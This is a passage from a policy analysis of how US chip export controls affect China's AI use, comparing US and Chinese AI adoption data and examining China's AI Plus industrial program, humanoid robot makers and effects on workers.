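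According to Luong, American controls mainly affect the training of frontier models and do little to limit wide adoption. A model that inspects products for defects can be small. A manufacturer can train an open-weight model further on pictures from its own production line and run it on modest equipment in the factory. Luong cites a factory in Guangdong where AI used data from high-definition cameras to improve quality inspection. Equipment repair rates fell by 20 percent, which saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. Luong also cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can do most of the routine work inside AI agents, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models.

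Small models could also use chips that large ones cannot. Luong notes that data centers in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity in 2025. Somala says that small, scattered clusters are poor for training a frontier model but adequate for running many separate copies of a smaller one. By June 2026, China's computing facilities as a whole were 71.4 percent utilized, according to Xinhua, so the country still had some unused capacity even as DeepSeek and Moonshot ran short.

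The argument is strong for factory inspection, but Luong extends it further than the evidence supports. Publishing a model's weights saves other companies the cost of training it but doesn't make it cheaper to run. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3, for example, but anyone who downloads K3 still needs a server full of advanced chips to run it. Inference costs less when the model is small, whether it is open or closed. Good small models often depend on large ones, and DeepSeek distilled several from its much bigger R1 model. If the controls hold back China's best large models, they could eventually hold back its small ones too.

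The claim about factory data is plausible but mostly untested. The Guangdong case shows that AI saved a factory money, but not that the factory's data gave Chinese developers a lasting lead over foreign ones. Pictures of defects in one company's circuit boards may be of little use to a tire maker, and neither company may want to share its data. Luong acknowledges a related problem. Tang Jie, a cofounder of Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered" and had become a leading bottleneck.

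Robotics will be an important test. Robots that follow spoken instructions use language models to interpret what people want and divide the job into steps, so millions of them could need a lot of inference. Some of these models are small for now. For example, researchers at the Shanghai AI Lab adapted a version of Alibaba's Qwen with about 3 billion parameters, roughly a thousandth of the size of K3, to control robots. If models of that size are good enough, robots could spread through Chinese industry with little hindrance from the controls.

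### Can efficiency replace the missing chips?

Chinese developers have also found ways to serve large models with less hardware. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token. Chan describes other methods that reduce the work of rereading earlier text or store parameters less precisely to save memory. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory for its cache as the previous version. Where cache memory is the limit, the same chips could serve up to four times as many conversations.

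Somala used an earlier round of such improvements to argue that China might overcome the controls entirely. If China had a fifteenth of America's hardware but ran models 30 times more efficiently, it could do twice as much inference as America. This assumes American companies don't adopt the same methods, many of which Chinese developers have published. Somala based the efficiency advantage partly on DeepSeek's R1 costing about a twenty-seventh as much as OpenAI's o1, but that comparison probably uses the prices the companies charged, which include profit.

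Efficiency can still help China adopt AI even if it does not change the compute gap. A hospital in Wuhan benefits when the same chip can process four times as many patient records, regardless of what American hospitals can do. But demand may grow faster than efficiency. Tencent's Hunyuan 3 model processed 68 times as many tokens in its first week as its predecessor had, according to TechNode. DeepSeek introduced its free-user limits two months after it released V4.1 Flash, so the improvement had evidently not freed enough capacity to meet demand.

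### Where the controls bind

Export controls have little effect on camera inspection, short chats and other work that a small model can do. They are most likely to restrict agents that run large models for long periods, such as those that write software, conduct research or review thousands of pages of contracts. A company can give such agents to a few hundred engineers despite the chip shortage, but giving them to tens of millions of office workers would be much harder. The shortage also limits services for the general public, which compete for chips with training and with customers who pay more.

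Beijing can reduce the damage by giving industry priority. Miller suspected that the Chinese government cared less about consumer applications than about using AI to raise production, and that it hoped to get a good return by concentrating its limited compute on industry. But Miller thought this would slow China's progress, because developers learn a great deal from consumers and ordinary business customers.

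The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad could tighten these limits further. Morrison Foerster describes its threshold as based on the amount of compute, so inference appears to count as well as training. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s. At 1,000 tokens a second per chip and 50 percent utilization, that many chips could provide 1.6 million workers with chat but only about 33,000 with agents.

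The rule should have less effect on the spread of Chinese models abroad than on Chinese companies' own services. If an Indian cloud company downloads an open-weight model from Moonshot and runs it for Indian customers, the company is not supplying compute to a Chinese firm. But if Moonshot served the same customers from a large data center it rented in Malaysia, the data center's owner or operator would need a license.

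How long the controls can limit China's use of agents depends on Chinese chip production. Under Epoch's optimistic assumption about memory, Huawei could make at least 12 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If each served 1,000 tokens a second at 50 percent utilization, those chips could supply 100 million workers with about 5 million tokens a day each, five times what the agents in the example use. If memory remains scarce, Chinese companies could still be rationing their best models in 2030.

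## Is the United States or China ahead in adoption?

By late 2026 many American commentators believed that China was adopting AI faster than the United States, despite its shortage of chips. In the February 2023 testimony, Ding had argued nearly the opposite, that China had a diffusion deficit and that analysts were overestimating its technology as a result. If China still has that deficit, good Chinese models should worry Washington less than they would if Chinese firms had become quick to adopt AI.

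### How Ding measured the deficit

In the Global Innovation Index for 2020, a United Nations agency ranks countries on dozens of indicators. Ding sorted indicators into two groups. The innovation group included the quality of a country's three best universities and the research spending of its three top firms. The diffusion group included links between businesses and universities. Ding then averaged each country's rankings within each group.

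| Average world rank, 2020 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China ranked almost level with the United States in innovation but about 20 places behind in diffusion. It ranked 83rd in the world for access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States. In the Senate testimony that September, Ding said that more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate. Ding also counted the universities that could train AI engineers to a reasonable standard and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China.

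Averaged ranks are a crude measure. If ten countries have almost the same score, a country can drop ten places by doing very slightly worse. The United States also had a deficit by this method. Its average rank was 15 places lower for diffusion than for innovation, compared with 33 places lower for China.

The choice of indicators probably exaggerated the difference. A country of 1.4 billion people can have three excellent universities and three firms with huge research budgets even if most of its universities and firms are mediocre. Cloud use and access to information technology are national averages, on which a large middle-income country will usually do worse. Part of China's measured deficit therefore reflects its size and income. Ding could fairly answer that a diffusion deficit means just this combination of excellence at the top and weakness elsewhere.

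The count of universities is harder to defend. A university qualified if it employed at least one researcher who had published a paper at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021. Ding wanted a test of quality, because the raw number of Chinese computer science graduates doesn't show how well they were taught. But publishing at such conferences is a sign of a university's capacity to innovate. A technical college that trained thousands of competent programmers and published nothing would fail the test, even though Ding's theory says such programmers matter most.

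All these figures date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT, and most concern older technologies. Cloud computing is the most relevant, since many businesses get AI through it, but employees can also use a chatbot on their phones at a company that has never paid for a cloud service. Ding listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, relying on Chinese reports from 2019 and 2020, but by 2024 Chinese factories had five times as many robots as American ones.

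Ding's *China's AI Implementation Gap* later offered some evidence about AI itself. A Chinese technology outlet reported in 2023 that many companies were not really using large models, which performed poorly on specialized industrial tasks and cost a lot to adapt. According to a 2020 report, fewer than a tenth of small and medium-sized Chinese firms had even begun projects to improve their operations with data-based predictions. Ding also acknowledged that adoption was slow outside China too. In an April 2024 survey, only 7 percent of American respondents used ChatGPT every day.

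Ding's measurement was reasonable evidence that China had been slow to spread earlier digital technologies. That was a good reason to expect slow adoption of AI, but we need newer data to know whether adoption has been slow.

### Use by the public

Microsoft, which sells AI services, publishes a widely cited comparison of AI adoption across countries. It estimates the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product during a given period. The estimates are based on anonymized data from more than a billion Windows devices, adjusted to account for people who use other devices. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports Microsoft's figures as 26.3 percent for the United States and 15.4 percent for China.

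The American figure had risen to 31.3 percent by the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). It reached 33.0 percent in the second quarter, ranking the United States 21st in the world, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) ("Microsoft report: AI adoption among the world's working-age population reaches 18.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026").

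The Chinese estimate is much less reliable. Windows data do not directly capture people who use AI only on a phone, and Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

Chinese official statistics show far higher adoption than Microsoft's 15.4 percent, which works out to about 150 million people. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which tracks internet use for the government, counted 602 million people who had used generative AI at least once in the second half of 2025. That was 42.8 percent of the population and 353 million more people than a year earlier.

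China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026) concludes that China is behind by comparing CNNIC's 42.8 percent with a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis survey in which 54.6 percent of working-age American adults used generative AI. But CNNIC's figure is a share of the whole population, including the children and retired people whom the American survey leaves out. China has roughly 977 million people of working age, judging by the population figures behind Microsoft's estimate. The two countries are level if about 89 percent of the users CNNIC counts are of working age, and China is ahead, with 62 percent, if all of them are.

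The St. Louis figure is also about twice Microsoft's estimate for the United States, while CNNIC's count is four times Microsoft's estimate for China. Some of the larger gap for China comes from timing, because Chinese use was growing very quickly, but the gap also suggests that Microsoft misses more users in China than in the United States. Ordinary people in the two countries probably use AI at similar rates. Anthropic's country data doesn't help with this comparison, because the company does not offer Claude in China.

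### Use in offices

Estimates of business adoption vary widely even within the United States. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown 2026) summarizes a Federal Reserve note that compared three surveys from the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that about 18 percent of firms used AI. In a survey of workers, about 41 percent used generative AI for their jobs. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta got about 78 percent by surveying executives and giving larger firms more weight.

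All three can be right. Suppose a town has 90 shops that employ five people each and ten companies that employ 1,000 each. None of the shops use AI. All ten companies do, but only 40 percent of their employees use it. The adoption rate is then 10 percent of firms, 38 percent of workers, or 96 percent if it counts everyone who works for a firm that uses AI.

Other American figures depend just as much on the sample. Ramp, a business payments company, found that 55.9 percent of the American businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. This measures actual spending, but only by businesses whose transactions Ramp can see. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares it with a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey of 1,719 people in 97 countries. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, and more than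 a third of respondents worked for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue.

China has no published equivalent of the U.S. Census Bureau's survey, which covers firms of every size, so researchers have to rely on polls by consultants and software companies. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares several of these polls and finds it unclear whether China has any advantage in diffusion. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports a later poll by the accounting firm KPMG.

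| Survey | What it counted | China | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organizations using generative AI | 83% | United States, 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents who regularly use AI at work | 56% (Greater China) | North America, 57% |
| KPMG, third quarter of 2026 | Companies with AI agents in their technology departments | 81% | All countries surveyed, 69% |

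China's large lead in the SAS survey came from a loose question about whether an organization used generative AI. American organizations were slightly ahead on full implementation in the same survey. CSIS describes McKinsey's figures as shares of organizations, but they seem to measure respondents' own use. In Greater China, 56 percent used AI for work (25 percent only for work and 31 percent also privately), compared with 57 percent in North America (15 and 42 percent). The KPMG comparison is not with the United States, and an agent in the technology department may never affect the rest of the company.

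In November 2026, the recruitment platform Zhaopin and several universities reported that 97.5 percent of Chinese professionals in their survey used AI at least once a week and 47.8 percent used it every day. Professionals who answer a recruitment site's survey are not typical of Chinese workers, so the trend is more informative than the level. Daily use rose by 16.3 percentage points in a year.

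### Do Chinese firms adopt AI faster?

An essay in Fortune on December 1, 2026, stated as fact that American businesses were adopting AI more slowly than China. Sonnenfeld, Pensalwar and colleagues (2026), in *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, urged Congress to address this while tightening the chip controls. Klaassen and McDonald had gone further, suggesting that China might be years ahead in deployment. No single study established this, and the claim seems to draw on several pieces of evidence that measure different things.

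One likely source is Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which found that 70 percent of surveyed organizations used generative AI in at least one part of the business in 2025, and that use had risen most in China and Europe over the previous year. This supports the word "faster," but a country where use is growing faster can still be behind. Which country's use grew faster also depends on the period. In the McKinsey figures that CSIS cites, use rose from 19 to 56 percent in Greater China and slightly more, from 16 to 57 percent, in North America. The Index and McKinsey's 2025 survey give the same figure for organizations using any kind of AI, 88 percent, so their numbers probably come from the same series of surveys.

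Chinese agencies cite a second source, an estimate by the research firm IDC that the share of Chinese industrial companies using AI models and agents rose from 9.6 percent in 2024 to 47.5 percent in 2025. China's planning agency cited it at a briefing on August 29, 2025, four months before the year ended. CNNIC repeated it the following February, so both agencies rely on a single estimate.

China Innovation Watch says a nearly fivefold rise in one year needs scrutiny but accepts that Chinese industry is moving from trials to real use faster than companies elsewhere. Such a rise could easily come from a change in the sample or in what IDC counted as use. Officials also had reason to publicize it, because the State Council had just announced AI Plus, a national program with targets for adopting AI across the economy. The gap between the 47.5 percent and the Census Bureau's 18 percent does not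 show that China is far ahead, because the American figure includes restaurants and landscapers.

The third source is a chart of industrial robot installations from Stanford's AI Index, which appeared with the Fortune essay when another site republished it. China does install far more robots than the United States, but that is evidence about factories, and most American companies do not run factories. Even Chan, who told Congress that China gives priority to adoption, credited American startups and businesses with spreading AI across the US economy.

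The claim that Chinese firms adopt AI faster is therefore plausible for growth in generative AI use during 2025 and for factory automation, but it has little support for businesses in general. A proper test would require asking the same questions of random samples of firms of every size in both countries, and none of these surveys did that.

### Use in factories

The evidence for a Chinese lead is strongest in manufacturing. In 2024 China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation, and the United States had 393,700. China also accounted for 54 percent of the industrial robots installed worldwide that year, up from 51.1 percent in 2023, while American installations fell, according to Stanford HAI. Robot counts are easier to compare than survey answers because nobody has to decide what counts as using a robot.

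China's lead in industrial robots is much smaller per worker than in total, because China has many times more factory workers than the United States. The per-worker lead could disappear, depending on who counts as a factory worker. Robot counts also mostly measure an older kind of automation, since many industrial robots repeat programmed movements without any AI. Robots are still a useful complement to AI, because a factory with many robots and sensors has more equipment for AI to control.

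Chinese manufacturers also seem to be ahead in using digital twins, which are computer models that engineers use to test changes to a machine or process before making them. Controls, Drives & Automation's *China ahead AI driven manufacturing* reports on an industry survey in which 84 percent of Chinese companies used digital twins at least partly in logistics, compared with 67 percent across all countries.

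Suppliers show a similar pattern. In August 2026 RAND published a study of 1,181 companies that develop AI in the two countries. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Chinese developers worked more on robotics, manufacturing, transportation and energy, while American developers worked more on software, healthcare, scientific research and cybersecurity. Because RAND studied developers, its results do not show how many factories or hospitals use AI products. They do suggest that a Chinese manufacturer looking for an AI product has more local suppliers to choose from.

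Chinese factories have adopted AI less fully than the government's showcases suggest. AI is involved in more than 70 percent of business activities at "lighthouse" factories, but the industry ministry selects these as models for others, so they are not typical. In *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications*, Zhu (2026) judged in January that AI was moving into core production but was still at an early stage. Companies mostly used it to save time and money, and a lack of good data and engineering held them back.

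### How deeply companies use AI

Most adoption figures do not distinguish a company that has reorganized its work around AI from one where a manager sometimes uses a chatbot to shorten emails. Ding's theory depends on that distinction, since electric power did little for factories until their owners reorganized them.

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three.

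Nobody appears to have asked Chinese executives the same questions, but smaller polls suggest that many Chinese companies are at a similar stage. Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026) reports on a Deloitte survey of 205 executives in China. Many could not work out what their returns on AI were, and almost half said the returns had fallen short of expectations, so the companies in that group already had AI projects in operation.

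The consulting firm PwC assessed 1,217 companies around the world and rated Chinese firms above the global average at putting AI to use, especially in projects that involve companies from several industries. They were weaker at letting AI systems make decisions and at moving money and people to where AI was working, according to Yicai's summary of the study. PwC's *Global AI Performance Study China Report* (2026) also found that a fifth of companies worldwide captured 74 percent of the economic gains from AI. If gains are that uneven, the number of companies using AI is a poor measure of how much a country benefits. PwC sells advice on adopting AI, so it has a reason to stress what its clients lack.

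The public also uses AI lightly. CNNIC reports that about three-quarters of Chinese users use generative AI mainly to get questions answered, and about a tenth use it to write code. OpenAI classified 49 percent of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations as asking questions and 40 percent as getting work done. CNNIC counted people, while OpenAI counted conversations from users in many countries, so the figures do not show which country uses AI more seriously.

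### Has the deficit persisted?

Ding measures a country's diffusion deficit against its own innovation capacity, so China would have no deficit if it trailed the United States equally in adoption and innovation. Chinese developers have trailed the American frontier by roughly half a year for most of the time since 2023. China's use of AI seems close to American levels among the public and in the larger companies that answer surveys, and China is ahead in factory automation. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the large deficit Ding measured in 2020.

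China's deficit has probably narrowed, and in some kinds of manufacturing it may have disappeared. The evidence for a general reversal is much weaker. Ding was originally concerned with the small and medium-sized firms where adoption of earlier technologies stalled, and the Chinese surveys cover these firms worst. Chatbots are also unusually easy to adopt, because a company needs no new equipment or specialists to start using one. China may therefore have spread chatbots quickly but still lack the engineers and cloud services that more difficult uses of AI require.

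By the same reasoning, the United States could have a diffusion deficit too. It leads the world in AI models but ranks 21st in Microsoft's estimate of AI use. The ranking overstates the problem, because several of the leaders are small, rich countries such as Singapore and Norway. But Ding's argument that China has a diffusion deficit was also based on rankings.

If China's adoption deficit had persisted, Washington could be patient. Chinese companies would get limited economic benefit from good models, however the models were trained, and the chip controls would matter mainly for military reasons. Patience is riskier if the deficit is narrower, because the United States couldn't count on slow Chinese adoption to protect its economic position. Measures that sped up American adoption would then be worth more. The chip controls might be worth more too, since capable adopters lose more from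 a chip shortage.

If the United States fell behind China in adoption overall, it would be in roughly the position Ding assigns to Germany before 1914, ahead in science but behind in adoption. A longer frontier lead would do little to close that adoption gap. Washington would have to make adoption its first priority, though it could still keep the export controls to slow China's use of AI while American firms caught up.

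The answer may also differ by sector. China's clearest advantage is in factories, where the chip controls have little effect. Only more automation in American factories would close that gap. In offices the two countries look about even, but American firms have a good chance of pulling ahead if they move from occasional chatbot use to using agents while Chinese firms are still short of chips.

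## How has China built its AI policy around adoption?

China's government has put adoption at the center of its AI policy, whether or not the country is ahead in adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the founding document of its AI Plus program, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods (including jobs, schools and health care), public governance and global cooperation.

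On the diffusion view, China's focus on adoption is roughly the right policy for a general-purpose technology. But Chinese leaders may have chosen it for other reasons, and those reasons affect what the chip controls can achieve.

### What AI Plus promises

The State Council called for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Its examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars, home appliances, wearables and robots, but it did not specify what the percentages are a share of. Lawfare's *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026) describes these targets as AI adoption across key sectors, which differs from the State Council's wording.

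The choice of denominator could greatly change the adoption rate. Suppose 90 percent of a city's households own a phone with AI features, while 10 percent of its companies use an AI agent. The city could report either figure, and the first would meet the 2027 target even if local businesses had barely changed how they worked.

The State Council's document does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at nearly any mental task. It does promise to support "breakthrough innovation in AI chips," along with software for them and very large computing clusters. In a panel transcribed in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI strategy at Nankai University, noted the absence of AGI but wrongly said the document left out chips too. He said both were missing because the government emphasizes spreading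 AI through production and daily life.

Much of the rest resembles what Ding calls skill infrastructure. The State Council wants AI teaching at every level of education, more skills training, closer ties between industry and education, and common technical standards. It also wants national pilot bases, which are shared sites where companies can test AI in their industry before paying for it themselves. It promised more public money for AI but did not say how much.

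### Plans for each sector

Ministries then translated the program into plans for particular industries. Eight agencies, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), completed the manufacturing plan in December 2025 and released it in January as MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). The agencies asked large state-owned companies to go first and provide places to try AI at scale. They encouraged local governments to give small companies vouchers for computing power and models, and they want to develop service companies that "understand AI and know industry." According to Harvard researcher Hao Chen, the targets extend to individual production processes in industries such as shipbuilding, steel and textiles.

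The National Development and Reform Commission and National Energy Administration issued a plan for energy, *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025). Another plan, which CSET translated as the *“AI + Education” Action Plan*, covers schools and universities. In October 2026, MIIT added one for software companies, a day after a State Council meeting on expanding AI Plus, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

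| Plan | Deadline | Main numerical targets |
|---|---|---|
| AI Plus | 2027 | More than 70% penetration of new smart devices and AI agents |
| AI Plus | 2030 | More than 90% penetration |
| Manufacturing | 2027 | 1,000 advanced industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets, 500 typical uses, 1,000 model companies |
| Software | 2028 | AI development platforms at more than 20,000 large software companies, 100 flagship agents |

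Officials can easily count most of these things, but none of them measures productivity. An industrial agent could count toward the 1,000 even if few factories used it.

In November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, announced that it would extend AI Plus through the five-year plan for 2026–30. It will prioritize work that is dangerous, dirty or exhausting, such as mining, work at heights and disaster relief, according to CCTV's *“十五五”时期我国将深化拓展“人工智能+”行动* (2026) ("China will deepen and expand AI Plus in the 15th five-year plan period"). The agency also wants practical uses to drive technical innovation, so that the needs of a mine or a hospital help determine what developers build. Ding puts more weight on the opposite direction, in which an existing invention spreads to many users, though the two can reinforce each other.

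### How a robot reaches the factory floor

Hao Chen and Harvard Business School professor Meg Rithmire studied how such plans work in practice. Their April 2026 working paper, summarized in the HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, calls China's strategy "diffusion-forward." In their account, the central government sets a goal and local governments turn it into their own mandates. State funds invest in companies that could help, and large manufacturers become the first customers. Chen and Rithmire call this system an "investor-state" because the government both regulates companies and owns shares in them.

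Local officials often promise more than Beijing asks. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) ("Chongqing action plan for promoting AI Plus"), from December 2025, aims for adoption of smart devices and agents to pass 70 percent in 2026, a year before the national deadline, and 80 percent in 2027.

Much of the money comes through more than 2,000 government guidance funds, which invest state capital in industries that officials want to develop. These funds have gathered commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) over two decades, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. That total covers many industries besides AI, and the committed money may not all have been invested. City governments also offer support. Jamestown Foundation's *Policy Support for Robotics Firms Shows Defense Integration* found that a humanoid robot company in Beijing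 with an official "little giant" designation could use more than a dozen support measures through a single city bureau.

Chen and Rithmire's main example is UBTECH, a Shenzhen-based maker of humanoid robots. Liuzhou's city government invested 200 million yuan (about $30 million) in UBTECH to bring it into the local car industry's supply chain. UBTECH also benefited from land grants and nearby suppliers and industrial customers. Its Liuzhou plant reportedly built its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its 1,000th that December.

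Early customers matter because humanoid robots do not yet work well enough to attract buyers on merit alone. In March 2025 a team of UBTECH robots was lifting boxes, assembling car parts and checking quality at a factory owned by the electric-car maker Zeekr, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It was the first publicly known case of humanoid robots working in a factory as a coordinated team. Customers like Zeekr let UBTECH find problems with its robots that are hard to discover in a laboratory.

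UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026. Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026) reports that total revenue doubled but the company still lost 339 million yuan. Humanoids brought in 590 million yuan at a gross margin of 66.8 percent, according to 定焦One's *优必选，追上了宇树？* (2026) ("Has UBTECH caught up with Unitree?"). That is about 640,000 yuan ($96,000) per robot, including any services sold with it. UBTECH's founder has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

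A rough calculation shows why few factories would buy one to save money. If a worker costs 100,000 yuan a year, and a robot does the same amount of work by running two shifts at half speed, the factory needs more than six years to recover the purchase price, not counting electricity and repairs. But at UBTECH's reported margin, each robot costs only about 210,000 yuan to produce. If competition pushed the price close to that, the robot would pay for itself in about two years. Early customers are probably buying partly to learn how to use the robots, or to please officials.

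### Why did China choose adoption?

One explanation is that Chinese leaders share something like Ding's view. In the April 2026 testimony, Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology that strengthens many industries, and that they do not aim for AGI. The best evidence is that China's 2017 national AI plan already aimed to integrate AI into fields such as manufacturing and health care, five years before the first American controls on AI chips.

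Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often exchanges views with government officials, gives a somewhat different reason. Di's *China's AI Strategy* compares the American pursuit of superintelligence to a Daoist's quest for immortality, and Chinese AI to a craftsman who keeps improving in one trade after another. Di doubts that the American breakthrough will ever come and expects the investment boom to collapse as the dot-com boom did. By this reasoning, applied AI is the safer investment because it already earns money from customers. The argument doesn't depend on adoption deciding which country leads the world economy. Di also wants China to win foreign markets for its AI quickly, even at a loss.

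The shortage of chips is another possible explanation. Chan attributes China's emphasis on efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a lack of compute and capital. Chan's earlier Brookings essay, *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), gives the same two reasons. Yutong Zhang, the president of Moonshot AI, said on the Davos panel that the company knew from the start that it could not simply add more compute. Zhang claimed that it had built models comparable to those of leading laboratories with 1 percent of their resources.

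This is good evidence about why Chinese developers value efficiency, but efficiency and adoption are different goals. DeepSeek and Alibaba have worked hard to make their models cheap to run, and both still talk about reaching AGI. Beijing's behavior also fits poorly with the idea that chip scarcity drives its policy. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, Chinese officials made companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. If Beijing had turned to adoption only because it lacked chips, it would presumably have let more of them in.

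AI Plus may also be ordinary industrial policy applied to a new product. China used guidance funds to develop electric vehicles, renewable energy and 5G networks before it used them for AI. That would explain why some features of AI Plus have little to do with productivity. Sales of smartphones and home appliances can help meet the national targets, for example, and Gong said the program also aims to raise domestic consumption. The manufacturing plan also calls for two or three globally influential companies and a secure supply of core technologies. Under the leading-sector view, but not under Ding's theory, there is a reason for a factory to choose a Chinese robot over a better foreign one.

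Each explanation fits a different part of the policy. Judging by the 2017 plan, Chinese leaders wanted to spread AI through industry well before chips became scarce. They did so with methods they already knew from industrial policy. Chip scarcity probably became a factor later and mattered most to AI companies, which needed models they could run with limited computing power.

### What scarcity would mean for the controls

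If a lack of chips did push China toward adoption, the American controls were part of the cause. A diffusion theorist could then argue that the controls helped China by steering it away from an expensive race and toward the policy more likely to bring lasting growth. The controls could backfire in this way even if Huawei never made a competitive chip. Selling China more chips might even slow its adoption of AI, if companies used them to train larger models and lost interest in using AI in factories.

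But with more chips, China could have carried out AI Plus and also run more agents, trained better models and given factories cheaper access to both. The controls would have helped China only if they kept it from neglecting adoption or wasting a great deal of money on frontier AI. Given the 2017 plan, neglect seems unlikely. Waste is more plausible, since large Chinese technology companies might have imitated American spending on data centers, although they had less capital.

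The controls have therefore probably changed Chinese developers' methods more than the Chinese government's aims. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* (2026) describes incentives to cut costs, use compute more efficiently and build a self-reliant chip industry. Cheaper models make adoption easier in China, though American companies can use many of them too.

The next few years may help distinguish between the explanations. If China emphasizes adoption mainly because chips are scarce, Beijing is likely to give more attention to frontier AI as Huawei produces more chips. If Chinese leaders believe adoption matters most, they will probably use the additional chips mainly for inference in factories, offices and hospitals.

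### Overcapacity and thin profits

China's industrial policy has often produced more goods than customers wanted. Local governments provide about 80 percent of the support, according to CSIS, and they compete to build up the same industries. Total profits in the electric-vehicle industry fell by 33 percent between 2017 and 2024. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment warns that AI Plus could lead to the same wasteful competition while local governments are short of money.

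Humanoid robots show early signs of this. In August 2026 UBTECH and Siemens opened a factory with room to build 10,000 robots, while UBTECH was selling fewer than 2,000 a year at its first-half pace. Its sales are growing fast enough that it may need the space. But Wang Xingxing, who founded UBTECH's rival Unitree, thinks factories are not ready for humanoids and that a breakthrough could take two to ten years. Chinese authorities warned about a bubble in November 2025, according to Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025).

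Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers’ Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half* (2026) reports that heavy research spending kept humanoid makers' profits under pressure in the first half of 2026. Unitree nevertheless earned 387 million yuan in the first nine months, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The same article reports that AgiBot, another Chinese company, shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half and had 43.1 percent of the world market. That implies worldwide sales of about 22,500 humanoids in six months, whereas China makes more than 550,000 ordinary industrial robots a year.

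Thin profits hurt robot makers and their investors, but they can help adoption. If too many companies make humanoids, prices fall and more factories can afford them. On the leading-sector view, a price war destroys the profits that make a new industry worth having, while on the diffusion view, much of that money goes to the companies that buy the robots. China loses more if the price war bankrupts the best producers, or if local governments fund duplicate factories instead of training.

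### Skills and displaced workers

Training is a weak point by Ding's standard. At Davos, Gong estimated that China was short of about 5 million workers with AI skills. Yet an interviewer speaking with Chen for the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia put urban youth unemployment at 13 to 20 percent. The mismatch suggests that Chinese universities produce many graduates but too few with the skills employers need. Chen expects AI to disrupt office jobs more than trades such as carpentry, which could make matters worse for graduates.

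Chen also found that local officials said little about workers whom AI might replace. The cities that lead in AI depend on migrant workers, but many lack a local hukou, the registration that gives a household access to public services. City officials therefore have little formal responsibility for them. If a factory in Suzhou replaces 500 migrants with machines, the city gets credit for modernizing, while the workers' home villages may bear much of the burden.

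The national government has given the problem some attention, with the State Council calling for assessments of the risk to employment and for innovation in fields that create jobs. In a 2025 case described by Lawfare, a court ruled that a Beijing company could not dismiss an employee simply because an automated system had replaced him. The company first had to try to renegotiate his contract, retrain him or move him to another job. The city's labor bureau then published the ruling as a model for similar disputes. Such protection could slow adoption by reducing what companies save on wages, though a company that must keep its workers also has a reason to teach them to use AI.

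### Rewarding reported adoption

By December 2026 the planning agency was reporting that AI had reached more than 80 percent penetration in China's key industries. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) repeats the figure without explaining which industries it covers or what a company must do to be counted. The figure cannot be compared directly with the 70 percent target, which concerns devices and agents, and it does not show that 80 percent of the work in those industries now involves AI.

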